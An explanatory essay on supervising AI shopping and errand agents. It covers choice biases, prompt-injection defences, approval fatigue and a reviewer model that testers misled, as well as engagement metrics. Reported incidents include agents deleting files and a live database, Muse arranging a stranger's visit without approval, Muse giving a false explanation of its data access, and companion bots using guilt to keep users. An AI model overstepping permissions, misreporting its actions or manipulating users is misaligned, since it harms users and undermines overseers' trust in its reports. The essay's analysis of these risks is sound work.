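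The position effect persisted when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain list of data, so the structured interfaces described earlier don't remove it. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference. Later versions of the study include newer models, among them Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, according to a poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues. Newer agents do better when one product is clearly best, but *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* still reports strong position effects that vary between model versions. A model update could therefore change which coat the agent buys even if every shop stays the same.

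Giving the model more time to reason may help. Wadi and Ma (2026) compared 7,000 sessions by five models with data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more products than people did, and a product's position affected their final choices mainly when they used less reasoning. But extra reasoning doesn't seem to protect agents as well against deliberate manipulation. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) tested attacks designed to move a product up an agent's ranking. For most models and kinds of product, extra reasoning made little or no difference to how well one of these attacks worked.

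Bansal and colleagues found a much stronger bias toward the first reply. In their simulated market, agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first. The order of the search results had little effect on most of the same models' choices, so a restaurant would have gained more by answering quickly than by ranking higher or cooking better.

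This bias may also explain why a wider search made the results worse. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and accepted early offers from them. A harness could reduce the problem by holding back all offers until a deadline and showing them together in random order. The model might still favour the offer listed first, but restaurants couldn't gain an advantage by replying within a second.

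### What the defences leave open

The most direct defence against injection is to keep instructions apart from page content. Besides labels and training, a developer can add a program that looks for signs of attack, as Meta does with Muse. CaMeL, a stricter design proposed by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich in 2025, uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes the plan. The other reads the pages but can't use tools, so a hostile page can't add a step such as "send an email".

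The page can still supply false information for a planned step. If the plan is to buy the coat with the best reviews, fake reviews can change which coat the agent buys. The design is also awkward when the agent has to change its plan after reading a page, as it did when the restaurant took bookings only by telephone.

Developers can also limit which sites the agent can reach. An agent that can contact only three known shops can't send the user's address to a stranger's server. But well-known sites are full of text by strangers, including product reviews and marketplace listings, and the instructions that misled Comet were on Reddit. If the agent can post on a permitted site, it can leak data there. A short list of sites may also leave out the shop with the best coat.

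Withholding credentials, as Muse does, protects the password but not an account the agent is already signed in to. It also leaves other private information exposed, such as the user's address or a friend's message about her health.

Asking the user to confirm each payment protects her money better than the other defences, as long as the agent doesn't control the approval screen. If an injected instruction tells the agent to buy a $400 coat, she should see the price and refuse. But the agent may already have leaked her data by then, because it can send a message without making a payment. The screen also shows her the $146 best-seller but not the identical $130 coat that the agent passed over, so she has little reason to refuse.

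A user's instructions can make an agent harder to mislead. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore position and prioritise price, the agents became much more sensitive to price and gave less weight to the shop's endorsement, although some position bias remained. Sellers have less room to persuade an agent told to buy "the cheapest wool coat in my size, whatever the shop recommends" than one told to buy "a good coat under $150". But the user may end up with a worse coat if the shop's recommendation really was better.

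## When the agent should ask, and what the user should check

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Book me a flight to Chicago for my sister's wedding on Saturday 16 January, up to $600." The fare is non-refundable. She can agree on a plan with the agent, approve individual actions, watch it work, take over the task, or read its log afterwards. If she steps in early, she has little to undo but also little of the agent's work to check.

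| Form of supervision | What she can catch | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing a plan | The agent intends to land after the ceremony | It later clicks on the wrong date |
| Approving an action | The ticket on the screen is for the 17th | The screen leaves out a cheaper flight |
| Watching live | The agent is comparing one-way fares | It acts faster than she can read |
| Taking over | Any mistake she notices in time | The agent has already paid |
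| Reading the log | The agent bought two tickets | The cancellation deadline has passed |

### From the plan to the log

Mistakes are easiest to correct while they are still in the plan. The agent might reply that it will look for flights that land on Friday evening and return on Sunday, and the user would realise that she forgot to mention Friday's rehearsal dinner. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes a worse misunderstanding, in which a user asks for help cleaning up a desktop and the assistant deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). A plan that read "delete 212 files" would have alerted the user.

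However, people often don't know what they left out until they see how the agent filled the gap. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a side panel that follows an agent's work and lists decisions the user never specified. The 16 participants noticed gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished result. They also reported more mental effort, especially when the panel's suggestions ran several steps ahead. Their tasks were building a web application and generating a video, which involve far more unstated choices than booking a flight, so a plan of a few lines may be enough for the wedding trip.

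Approval works best when the request is narrow. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, advises developers to tie each approval to one exact effect and never to a goal. The system should also check, just before it acts, that nothing has changed. If the fare rises from $580 to $595 while the user is reading the request, the agent should ask again, even though both prices are within her limit.

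Users who watch an agent work can catch it going about a task the wrong way. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day, about waits of a few seconds to several minutes. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the running record of the agent's reasoning unreadable, and watching it often felt like a waste of time. One participant missed the end of a run despite watching for it, and said this happened all the time.

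When participants left the page, 11 of the 12 switched to other work and seven to their phones or social media, and some stayed away longer than they had intended. They couldn't plan the time because they didn't know whether the agent would need five seconds or an hour. These were experienced users, and two-thirds were engineers or designers who had some idea of what they were looking at. A typical shopper probably gets even less from watching. One participant without a technical background had given up on evaluating the agent and just trusted it.

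Watching an agent run an errand isn't worth the user's time. If she values her time at $20 an hour and the agent saves her $15, watching it for 45 minutes cancels out the gain.

A user can take over and correct what she sees the agent doing, but only if she is quick enough. Summer Yue, who directs alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had to scramble to stop an agent from deleting her inbox, and called it a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media. The agent was OpenClaw, which Axios notes is not a Meta product. Yue had time to react, but the newsletter Next Gen Operator describes a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. No one can supervise that by watching, so the agent has to ask first or lack the access to do it.

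A log is useful for mistakes that the user can still undo. If she finds a second ticket on the day of purchase, she may be able to get her money back under the airline's 24-hour rule. Muse's log also lists every permission she has approved and what the agent plans to do next, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026). She can therefore use it to find a forgotten permission or stop a job before it runs again.

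### What a confirmation is worth

By the delegation rule, the flight isn't worth handing over without supervision, since the agent saves $15 of the user's time and its mistakes cost her $30 on average. A confirmation takes some of her time and removes part of that loss. If k is the cost of the check and c is the share of errors it catches, her expected cost is

k + (1 − c) × 0.05 × $600

Suppose the check takes three minutes, which cost her $1.

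| Share of errors she catches | Expected cost | Net gain from delegating |
|---|---|---|
| No check | $30 | −$15 |
| 30% | $22 | −$7 |
| 53% | About $15 | About zero |
| 90% | $4 | $11 |

Delegating the flight is worthwhile only if she checks the booking carefully. If she gets into the habit of approving without reading and catches only 30% of the errors, she would do better to book the flight herself. If she delegates it anyway, she is still better off checking, because even at that rate the check prevents $9 of losses for $1.

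The sum is slightly too favourable because it leaves out what happens after she refuses. If she then books the flight herself, she loses the $15 saving in 4.5% of cases, or about 68 cents on average.

She should compare the ticket with the wedding invitation rather than with the agent's summary of her request. If the agent misread the date, the summary and the ticket will agree, and both will be wrong. An error in the name, date, airports or arrival time can make the flight worthless, so she should spend most of her three minutes on those. After that she can check the total with baggage and the cancellation terms.

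For a hotel booking, the equivalent check covers the dates, the address and whether the rate is refundable. For a message, it covers the recipients and any promises in the text.

### Approval fatigue

In the flight example, a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 30% costs the user $18 per booking. Suppose the rate falls because the agent also asks ten trivial questions, such as whether to close a cookie notice or sort the results by price. Each takes a few seconds to answer, but the greater harm is that she stops reading the question about the ticket.

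The strongest figures on how badly people check come from an Anthropic experiment. Respira's *The approve button is gone. What replaces it* (2026) reports that paid professional testers approved 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands, catching 13.6%. After fifty prompts, they caught only 5%. If the user checked flights that badly, her expected cost would be about $27 at the 13.6% rate and $29.50 at the 5% rate, hardly better than not checking.

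She would probably do better than the testers, because the difference between the 16th and the 17th is easier to spot than a dangerous command that looks much like a safe one. The testers may also have cared less about a company's test computer than she does about her own $600. The account is also second-hand, from an essay about why companies are removing the approval button. The drop after fifty prompts is more relevant to her than the exact rates, since it suggests that even people paid to watch closely stop doing so.

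Another widely repeated figure is weaker evidence. According to the newsletter Next Gen Operator, Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. The newsletter takes this as a sign of rubber-stamping, but if most requests are fine, a careful user should approve nearly as many as a careless one. Suppose 5% of requests contain an error and a user never refuses a correct one. She approves 95.5% of all requests if she catches 90% of the errors, and 98.5% if she catches 30%.

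A log entry showing that the user approved an action also doesn't show whether she read the request, as tianpan.co (2026) points out. The blog suggests recording how often she has recently approved that kind of action. If she has allowed every one for two weeks, her latest approval is weak evidence that she considered the request. A provider could also record how long the request was on her screen, although a few seconds may be enough for a flight she has already looked up.

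Programmers seem to supervise agents differently as they gain experience with them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to be moving from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong, rather than just getting tired of approvals. This suits programming, where people can read the agent's work and restore an earlier version, but a buyer who steps in after the agent has paid for a non-refundable ticket can't get the money back.

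Too many requests for approval can also lead people to remove the protection. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that some users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, respond to frequent interruptions by switching to a mode without restrictions. This is the mode in which GPT-5.6 deleted users' files. A sizeable minority inside OpenAI had approved in advance every command that begins with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Others approve commands they don't understand.

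Auto-review, OpenAI's remedy, gives most of these decisions to a second agent. In an illustrative snapshot of coding work inside OpenAI, it reviewed 720 requests that would otherwise have interrupted someone, denied 7, and left 3 for the user. The reviewer doesn't get bored and has no task of its own to finish, so it has less reason to approve a risky step. But it let through about a tenth of the invented test cases in which an agent was overeager, and testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

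A reviewer of this kind can recognise an attempt to upload private files to a stranger's server, because almost nobody would want that. But unless someone has told it, it can't take into account that the user has a rehearsal dinner on Friday at five. A second agent could therefore reduce the number of security questions she has to answer, but the first agent would still need to ask her about her plans.

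### The rules for Muse and Dots

Meta's rules for its agent Muse depend on the task. The user must approve every purchase. Muse also shows her each email and waits before sending it, but she can let it do tasks other than purchases without asking each time, and choose how long that permission lasts. She can also let it read her email but not send any, and set how often it checks in with her. Meta executives told Axios that the company chose this mix partly to avoid approval fatigue.

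Some of Meta's rules apply without asking the user. According to Meta, Muse ignores one-time codes and password-reset links in a connected inbox. Brave's test attack on Comet relied on a one-time code. A rule like this can't tire users with repeated requests, and hardly anyone needs an exception to it.

Dots have a similar rule for purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, where each face or fingerprint check also creates a record that may help in a dispute, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). But a Dot can also make approved purchases with a card that a shop has already saved, so Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* recommends that users write their own rule covering every payment method.

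Under the suggested rule, the Dot can't make purchases or start free trials or subscriptions without the user's explicit approval, and it must first give the full cost, including shipping, taxes and recurring charges. A budget limits spending but doesn't authorise a purchase, so a request to "find a coat under $150" doesn't allow the Dot to buy one. A second rule lets the Dot draft emails but not send them until the user has approved the exact wording and the recipients, and each message needs its own approval.

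These written rules are useful, but they are weaker than a fingerprint check, which doesn't depend on the model. The model has to interpret a written rule correctly and still be following it three weeks later. Mittal and colleagues found that even explicit instructions don't always work. If a setting offers the same protection, the user should choose the setting. For example, she can remove the Dot's access to a shop where her card is saved, or delete the card.

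Companies that sell agents for work often use a simpler rule, under which the agent can read without asking but must ask before it changes anything. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* has a similar default for actions that change data, although the person who sets up the agent can relax it. This rule is easy to understand and hard for an agent to misjudge, but it would produce many needless requests for a consumer, because putting a coat in a basket counts as a change.

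The Model Spec, by contrast, guides how a model should judge a situation instead of listing actions that need permission. OpenAI expects an agent to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. For the flight, the agent would choose a sensible departure time without asking, but wouldn't enroll the user in the airline's loyalty scheme. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI tells the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask where appropriate. The model should take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Text from websites has no authority by default, so a page can't widen the agent's scope.

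Such guidance can cover cases that nobody listed in advance, but it depends on the model recognising that it is unsure. Shome and colleagues found that agents lacked this ability, and they count the lack among the five main obstacles for ordinary users. According to Futurism's *OpenAI's Agent Has a Problem*, an early Operator customer also complained that the agent didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to. Those agents date from 2025, and newer models may judge better, but OpenAI itself wrote that its models did not yet fully follow the document. For a $600 payment, a fixed rule to ask is safer than relying on the model to judge when to ask.

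### The keyboard sale

Cloudscape, a guide to interface design, gives three options for how long an approval in a permission dialog lasts. The user can allow an action once, for the rest of the conversation, or always. The longer options save her time because they also cover actions she hasn't seen yet.

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a YouTuber in Toronto, had Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. According to Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace*, his screenshots show Muse negotiating with a buyer, giving out the location and arranging a pickup between 8 and 10 in the evening. Robb was away when the buyer came to his building at about 9.15. At 9.27 the buyer received an automatic message that read "Yep, I'm here!"

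Robb said he hadn't approved the deal or the visit. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) later reported his explanation that a standing permission for Marketplace messages had let Muse make the arrangement. He said he had expected it to ask again before anyone visited. The buyer left after about 20 minutes without the keyboard.

So Muse may have stayed within the permission as Meta's software applied it. A permission defined by the tool the agent uses, such as "send messages", covers a harmless reply about whether the keyboard works with a Mac as well as one that gives a stranger the seller's address. A better rule would let Muse answer questions about the item but require the user's approval for any message that commits him to a price, a time or a place, or reveals where he lives.

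That rule is harder to enforce, because a program has to read each message and decide whether it contains a commitment. A second agent like Auto-review could do this, though it would make some mistakes. Until products offer such a check, the user can limit a standing permission to conversations in which a bad reply would do little harm, and give it an end date. The only evidence for the case is Robb's screenshots and his own account, so it shows how a broad permission can go wrong but not how often it does.

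OpenAI plans to allow longer permissions for purchases too. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*, users will be able to set spending limits and conditions for specific products, and a Dot will then buy without asking each time. This seems sensible for a known brand of coffee at a known price. But a $600 limit on the flight would allow a ticket for the wrong day, as would an open mandate that didn't specify the date.

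### When the agent's account is wrong

All of these checks depend on the user seeing what happened. Suppose she would normally catch 90% of wrong flights, but in a quarter of them the agent's report hides the mistake, for example by giving the date she asked for instead of the date it booked. Her catch rate falls to 67.5%, and her expected cost rises from $4 to $10.75. Without her being able to notice, her net gain from delegating the flight shrinks from $11 to $4.25.

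An agent can be wrong about itself, even about its own access to data. The journalist Jason Aten reported that Muse had obtained his private messages although he had switched off Full Disk Access, the Mac setting that lets a program read them. When he asked how, Muse replied that it was syncing notifications from his device. NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions* reports that the Meta executive David Singleton disputed Aten's account, saying that Muse can't read messages unless the user completes several permission steps. He also said that Muse's explanation was inaccurate.

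The accounts still conflict, and it isn't clear what happened on Aten's computer. Either the permission settings failed or, if Meta is right, its agent Muse gave Aten a false explanation of how it had reached his private messages. In both cases, Aten couldn't settle the matter by asking Muse.

This is a general weakness of language models. When a user asks a model why it did something, the model writes a plausible answer based on the text in its context, not on a record of its own workings. The answer may well be correct if that text includes a log of the agent's actions, but otherwise it may be a guess. A model can therefore give a false answer without intending to deceive. Muse's message to the keyboard buyer was also false, and the agent later suggested changing its automatic replies so that they wouldn't say Robb was at home unless it had checked.

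The user should therefore prefer evidence that the agent didn't write. For a flight, she can open the airline's confirmation email instead of reading the agent's summary. Her card statement shows what she paid, and her sent mail shows what the agent told people. Meta advises British users to ask Muse what it has access to. That is a convenient start, but given Aten's experience, the settings are a better place to check, both in the app and on the phone or computer.

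A log that the harness writes automatically, as each click or message happens, is good evidence of what the agent did, but a summary that the model writes afterwards is only as reliable as the model. Products should show users which of the two they are reading, and the approval screen for a flight should take the date and price from the airline's data. The payment mandates described earlier already work this way for purchases, because the shop signs the order and a program without a language model displays it. Nothing comparable exists for most of what an agent does, such as telling the user that it has cancelled a subscription or that a shop refused a refund. In those cases, the user should ask to see the company's reply and, if there isn't one, assume the job isn't finished.

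### Whether asking defeats the purpose

When ChatGPT agent came out, Futurism's *OpenAI's New AI Agent Takes One Hour to Order Food* repeated the outlet's objection to Operator that a user who has to approve everything important can't start a task and walk away.

The same article contains a partial answer. Isa Fulford of OpenAI had the agent order cupcakes, which took it almost an hour. She said this was still easier than doing it herself, because she didn't want to do it. She spends only a minute on the task if she does something else while the agent works and then checks the order, but the whole hour if she has to watch. The objection therefore applies fully to constant watching but much less to a single question at the end.

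It also applies to questions that aren't worth asking. A request pays for itself when the loss it prevents is greater than the time it takes:

chance of an error × share of errors caught × loss > cost of the check

For the flight, a careful check costs $1 and prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × $600 = $27 in losses. For a grocery order in which a mistake wastes $10, it prevents only 45 cents, so a three-minute check isn't worthwhile. A 20-second glance at the list costs 11 cents and is worthwhile if it catches even a quarter of the mistakes. Hardly any question about filling a basket is worth the interruption, because the user can empty it with a click. An agent that asked only when the benefit clearly exceeded the cost would interrupt her once during the flight booking and not at all during most searches.

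The objection is stronger when the user is slow to reply. If the agent finds the last cheap seat at two in the afternoon and she doesn't see its question until six, she loses the seat. She can avoid this by agreeing at the start on what the agent may buy without asking, such as one ticket on Friday 15 January, landing before three, for at most $600. But she is then checking the plan instead of the purchase, so she won't catch a mistake the agent makes while booking unless she reads the airline's email in time to cancel.

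Some tasks need her judgement too often for any of this to help. An agent planning the wedding itself would have to ask about the guests, the music, the food and which relatives shouldn't sit together, and each answer would raise further questions. She could save time by approving its choices without thinking, but she wouldn't get the wedding she wanted. The agent can still collect prices and check which rooms are free, and leave the choices to her.

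## Time spent as a measure of usefulness, and why delegation breaks it

If an agent planning a wedding asked its user about every guest, song and dish, it would keep her in the app for hours. An agent maker that judged the product by minutes of use would count this as a success, even though she had delegated the planning to save time.

Companies still have sensible reasons to measure time spent. They can't observe what a result is worth to a user, but their servers record every visit and message at almost no cost. The data also arrives quickly, so a company can show a new design to half its users and learn within days which half stayed longer. And because people are free to leave, a long visit seems to show that they found it worth their time. Economists call this revealed preference, which means inferring what people want from what they choose.

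For many products, time spent is a good enough measure of usefulness. It fails when people stay longer than they meant to, or when a product is slow to give them what they came for.

### Impulses and considered preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of people who stay on a platform too long. The platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, so greed can't explain the outcome. Its mistake is to assume that people's behaviour reveals their preferences.

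The model splits the user into two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts to whatever is on the screen. "System 2" thinks ahead, and the researchers count only its judgement as what the user really wants. Suppose she is watching short videos:

- Each video has a chance p of catching her impulses, and then she watches the next one without deciding to. (This p has nothing to do with the one in the delegation rule.)
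- Otherwise system 2 decides whether she stays.
- After each video there is a chance q that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to her.
- A video she wants is worth v on average, and every video costs her W, the value of what she could have done instead.

On these assumptions she watches an average of 1/(1 − q) videos that she wants and another p/(1 − p) on impulse. Her net benefit from a visit is

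(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The first part is her gain from the videos she wanted, and the second is the time she loses on the rest. With v = 2 and W = 1, four versions of the platform compare as follows:

| Version | p | q | Videos per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 9 |
| More tempting | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| More worthwhile | 0.5 | 0.95 | 21 | 19 |
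| Slightly more tempting still | 0.92 | 0.9 | None, as she stays away | 0 |

The more tempting and the more worthwhile versions produce visits of nearly the same length, but she gains 19 times as much from the worthwhile one. A company that looked only at session length would be pleased with both. If it then made the tempting version slightly more tempting, a visit would last 21.5 videos and leave her 1.5 worse off. Using System 2, she foresees this and stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of a platform's heaviest users quit "cold turkey".

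They compare the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guests were hoping someone would take it away. The same host would be right to refill the salad. A company that discouraged all long visits would also be making a mistake, because some are worthwhile. It has to find out which kind of content it is serving, perhaps by asking a small number of users.

The model shows that time spent can be a misleading measure of usefulness, but not how often it is. It also assumes that system 2's preferences determine what is good for the user, though someone might reasonably think that an unplanned hour of silly videos was well spent. The model doesn't fit chat exactly either, because videos can play one after another, while a chatbot's user has to type the next message, so staying takes at least a small decision. A chatbot can still appeal to her impulses, particularly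 when she tries to leave.

### Pressure to stay, and slow searches

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai sell friendship, romance or emotional support more than help with tasks. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 such farewells, the companion used one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), and others hinted at something the user would miss.

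In experiments with 3,300 American adults, the tactics raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of anger or curiosity rather than enjoyment, and the tactics made them more inclined to quit the app and to speak badly of it. In Kleinberg's terms, the apps had raised p. Even a 14-fold increase probably amounts to little extra time, since people normally write very little after saying goodbye.

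Most chats also end without a goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues found goodbyes in roughly 12% to 23% of conversations across three collections of chatbot conversations. But the rate rose with the number of messages, to over half in the longest conversations, so the pressure would fall mostly on the heaviest users. The study covers companion apps, not general assistants such as ChatGPT, and it measured whether people intended to quit rather than whether they did.

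Time spent can be a misleading measure even when nobody is applying pressure. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked residents of New York and New Jersey to choose an event from several thousand in New York City. One group used ordinary filters for date and type, another used a chatbot, and a third used a hybrid of both. Some participants could win real tickets to the event they picked, so they had a reason to choose well. Allu and Kagan then measured how much each person valued their choice, using a procedure that gives people an incentive to answer truthfully.

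People who had only the chatbot spent 26% longer than the others and chose events they valued less. People who had both chat and filters valued their choice about 22% more than chat-only users did, and filters alone did about as well as the combination. A company that ranked the three designs by session length would have picked the chatbot, even though its users valued their choices least.

Allu and Kagan give two reasons. Without a menu, chat users had to guess what the catalogue contained, so they searched too narrowly or asked for kinds of events it didn't have. They also put their effort into writing requests and waiting for replies, and then often took one of the first suggestions. Newer models didn't improve the results. People looking for a particular artist, venue or team did just as well with chat, and the losses came mainly from people browsing.

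The experiment didn't test delegated agents, but its results suggest that they may disappoint users who make open-ended requests. Someone who asks an agent for "something fun on Friday" also starts from an empty text box, and may see even fewer of the alternatives.

### Forty minutes of chat and four of delegation

Usefulness is V − wT, where V is the value of the result minus what the user pays for it, w is the value of an hour of her time, and T is the number of hours she spends. The w corresponds to W in Kleinberg's model. Suppose a weekend trip is worth $60 more to her than it costs, and she values her time at $20 an hour.

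| How she plans the trip | Her time | V | wT | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In conversation with a chatbot | 40 minutes | $60 | $13.33 | $46.67 |
| By delegating it to an agent | 4 minutes | $60 | $1.33 | $58.67 |

She spends 90% less time with the agent than with the chatbot, but the agent is $12 more useful to her, an increase of about a quarter. The chatbot still looks ten times as successful as the agent when success is measured by time spent.

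That $12 gain disappears if the agent chooses a trip worth $12 less to her. If its trip were about 18% worse, which is how far the chat users' events fell short of the hybrid users', V would drop by nearly $11 and she would gain only about a dollar from delegating. So the quality of the result still matters a great deal, even when delegating saves a lot of time.

When a user plans a trip in a chat, some of the time she spends makes the trip better, because she learns about the towns and changes her mind about the dates. A longer conversation can therefore be a good sign. When she delegates the task to an agent, extra minutes more often mean that she had to explain the request again, correct a mistake or take over. If a company tuned its agent to increase time spent, the easiest way would be to have it ask more questions and write longer reports.

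Rewarding the agent for using as few minutes as possible would be just as wrong. An agent judged only on speed would skip the three-minute check of the flight to Chicago. This would improve its maker's figures, but users would end up flying on the wrong day.

The problem matters more for agents than for search engines. Rothschild, Immorlica and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Digital Search*, point out that someone reading a list of links can compare the sources and correct a bad ranking herself. Because the user made the decision, clicks and time on a page only had to show the company how well its system was doing. A user may never see the options an agent rejected, so she needs some other evidence that it acts in her interest before she can delegate to it.

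Rothschild and colleagues expect sellers and platforms to compete less for attention and more on satisfying users' preferences. They also warn that agents built for speed or engagement could reward sellers who reply early or position themselves cleverly over those with better products. The tests in which agents nearly always took the first offer suggest this danger is real.

### Why users come back

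Return visits look like a better measure of usefulness than time spent. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) takes this view, saying that the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

Frequent use may mean that an agent is useful, but there are other possible explanations. Suppose three people each open their agent on five days in a week, so that all three count as daily users on those days. The first hands over five errands and spends three minutes on each. The second has stopped deciding for himself what to cook or whom to reply to, and feels uneasy when the agent is unavailable. The third delegated a single refund on Monday and has come back four times because the agent keeps sending the wrong form.

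Return visits to redo failed jobs can make a failing product look popular for a while. If a share f of attempts fails and the user retries until the job is done, each job takes 1/(1 − f) attempts on average. When f rises from 20% to 50%, the average rises from 1.25 attempts to 2, so visits per job increase by 60%. The worse agent gets more visits until the user eventually gives up, much as Kleinberg's user stops opening the app.

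A company could remove much of this error if it sorted visits by cause. Its records normally contain enough information to show whether a user came to start a new task, correct an old one or reply to a notification from the agent.

Trust and dependence are harder to separate because both lead users to give the agent new tasks. A user may come back because the agent has earned her trust, or because it holds her preferences, passwords and a dozen scheduled jobs that she would have to set up again elsewhere. Companies would have better evidence of usefulness if she could export her settings to a rival in a few minutes and still stayed.

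### Measures that could replace minutes

The most obvious alternative to time spent is the number of tasks the agent completes correctly. This number rises when the agent completes five errands for a user, but not when a user has to visit four times about a refund. But the provider often doesn't know whether a task went well. It can see that the agent ordered a coat, but perhaps not that the coat didn't fit. The provider could also raise its score by steering users towards easy tasks, or by counting a task as complete when the user merely stopped complaining.

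Time saved, minus time spent supervising, is closer to what people want from an agent. For the trip, that would be 40 minutes minus the four the user spent on instructions, questions and checks. But nobody observes how long she would have taken without the agent, so she has to estimate the 40 minutes, and people who have paid for a subscription may estimate too high. Saving time also matters little if the result is bad, so quality has to be measured too.

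Users' later regret is a partial measure of how useful an agent was. A company can ask users a week after a trip whether they would make the same choice again, and it can count returns, cancellations and disputed charges. Immediate ratings can be unreliable, as OpenAI learned in 2025 when an update made ChatGPT too agreeable. After withdrawing the update, the company said it was working on measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer at the time.

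Such surveys can be simple. In the live-events experiment, satisfaction ratings agreed with the money values on most measures. But users can't judge a purchase against alternatives they don't know about. The user who paid $146 for a best-selling coat would give the agent the top rating if she never heard of the identical one for $130. To catch such cases, someone would have to compare a sample of purchases with the alternatives the agent passed over.

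Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to combine quality, time and cost in one number, which they call Agentic ROI (return on investment):

Agentic ROI = (quality gained × time saved) ÷ cost

The quality gained is how much better the agent's result is than the one a person would produce alone. The time saved accounts for time spent on prompting, corrections and checking, which is a strength of the formula. If either value is negative, the formula counts it as zero.

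That rule gives strange results for errands. Suppose the agent books the same trip the user would have booked herself, in 4 minutes instead of 40. The quality gained is zero, so the Agentic ROI is zero, although by V − wT she is $12 better off. For most errands, people just want the result they would have got themselves, with less work.

Dividing by cost also exaggerates small price differences. If two agents give the same result in the same time, but one costs $2 a task and the other 20 cents, the cheaper one scores ten times as high even though it saves only $1.80. As the price approaches zero, the score grows without limit, so the formula is useless for comparing agents that cost nothing. Like the delegation rule, it also gives too little weight to rare disasters, since one deleted photo library in 10,000 tasks hardly affects average quality.

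To test the formula, Liu and colleagues surveyed 34 people who regularly used agents, 14 of them AI practitioners. Across five areas of use, average Agentic ROI and average usability ratings had a correlation of 0.95. But that correlation is based on only five points, and the same people supplied the ratings of usability, quality and time saved. Someone who likes coding agents will probably rate them well on everything. The researchers also estimated the cost of a task by dividing the subscription price by the largest number of tasks the plan allows, which understates the cost for anyone who runs fewer tasks.

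The survey found that agents save the most time on coding and research and little on online shopping and personal assistance. Designers have spent years making shopping apps quick, so people can often tap through a purchase faster than they can describe it to an agent. Agents helped more with tasks that have many steps, and with simple ones that the user can't do at the time, such as ordering coffee while driving. Respondents didn't much mind waiting, since they did other things meanwhile, but they found it hard to write good instructions.

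The survey's finding raises doubts about Muse and Dots, which their makers advertise for shopping and personal errands. But the survey predates both products, and an agent that already has the user's size and address needs fewer instructions.

None of these measures is good enough alone. A provider that wanted to know whether its agent was useful could report correct completions together with the time users spent, ask users later whether they had regrets, and list serious losses separately so that an average doesn't hide them. This would be more expensive and slower than counting visits.

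### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about engagement

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that "less time in the product is a sign it worked". Its example was ChatGPT agent, which could book a doctor's appointment while the user was elsewhere. The company also began to suggest breaks during long sessions. It has a commercial reason to mean what it wrote, because most subscribers pay the same amount however long they use the product.

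OpenAI's instructions to its models take a similar position in less detail. The *Model Spec* (2025) forbids a model to pursue goals of its own, such as generating revenue or selling upgrades for OpenAI. If someone short of money asks about a paid plan and needs only quick coding hints and help with emails, the model should say that the free plan may be enough. The list of forbidden goals is explicitly incomplete and doesn't mention time spent. OpenAI's later explanation, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), says the rule commits the company to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for "non-beneficial time-on-site".

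The Model Spec treats an agent's demands on the user's attention as something to limit. An agreement about what the agent may do should prevent unnecessary interactions, both while the two sides are reaching it and afterward. The Model Spec even counts producing text as a possible side effect, because it can use up the user's time and money.

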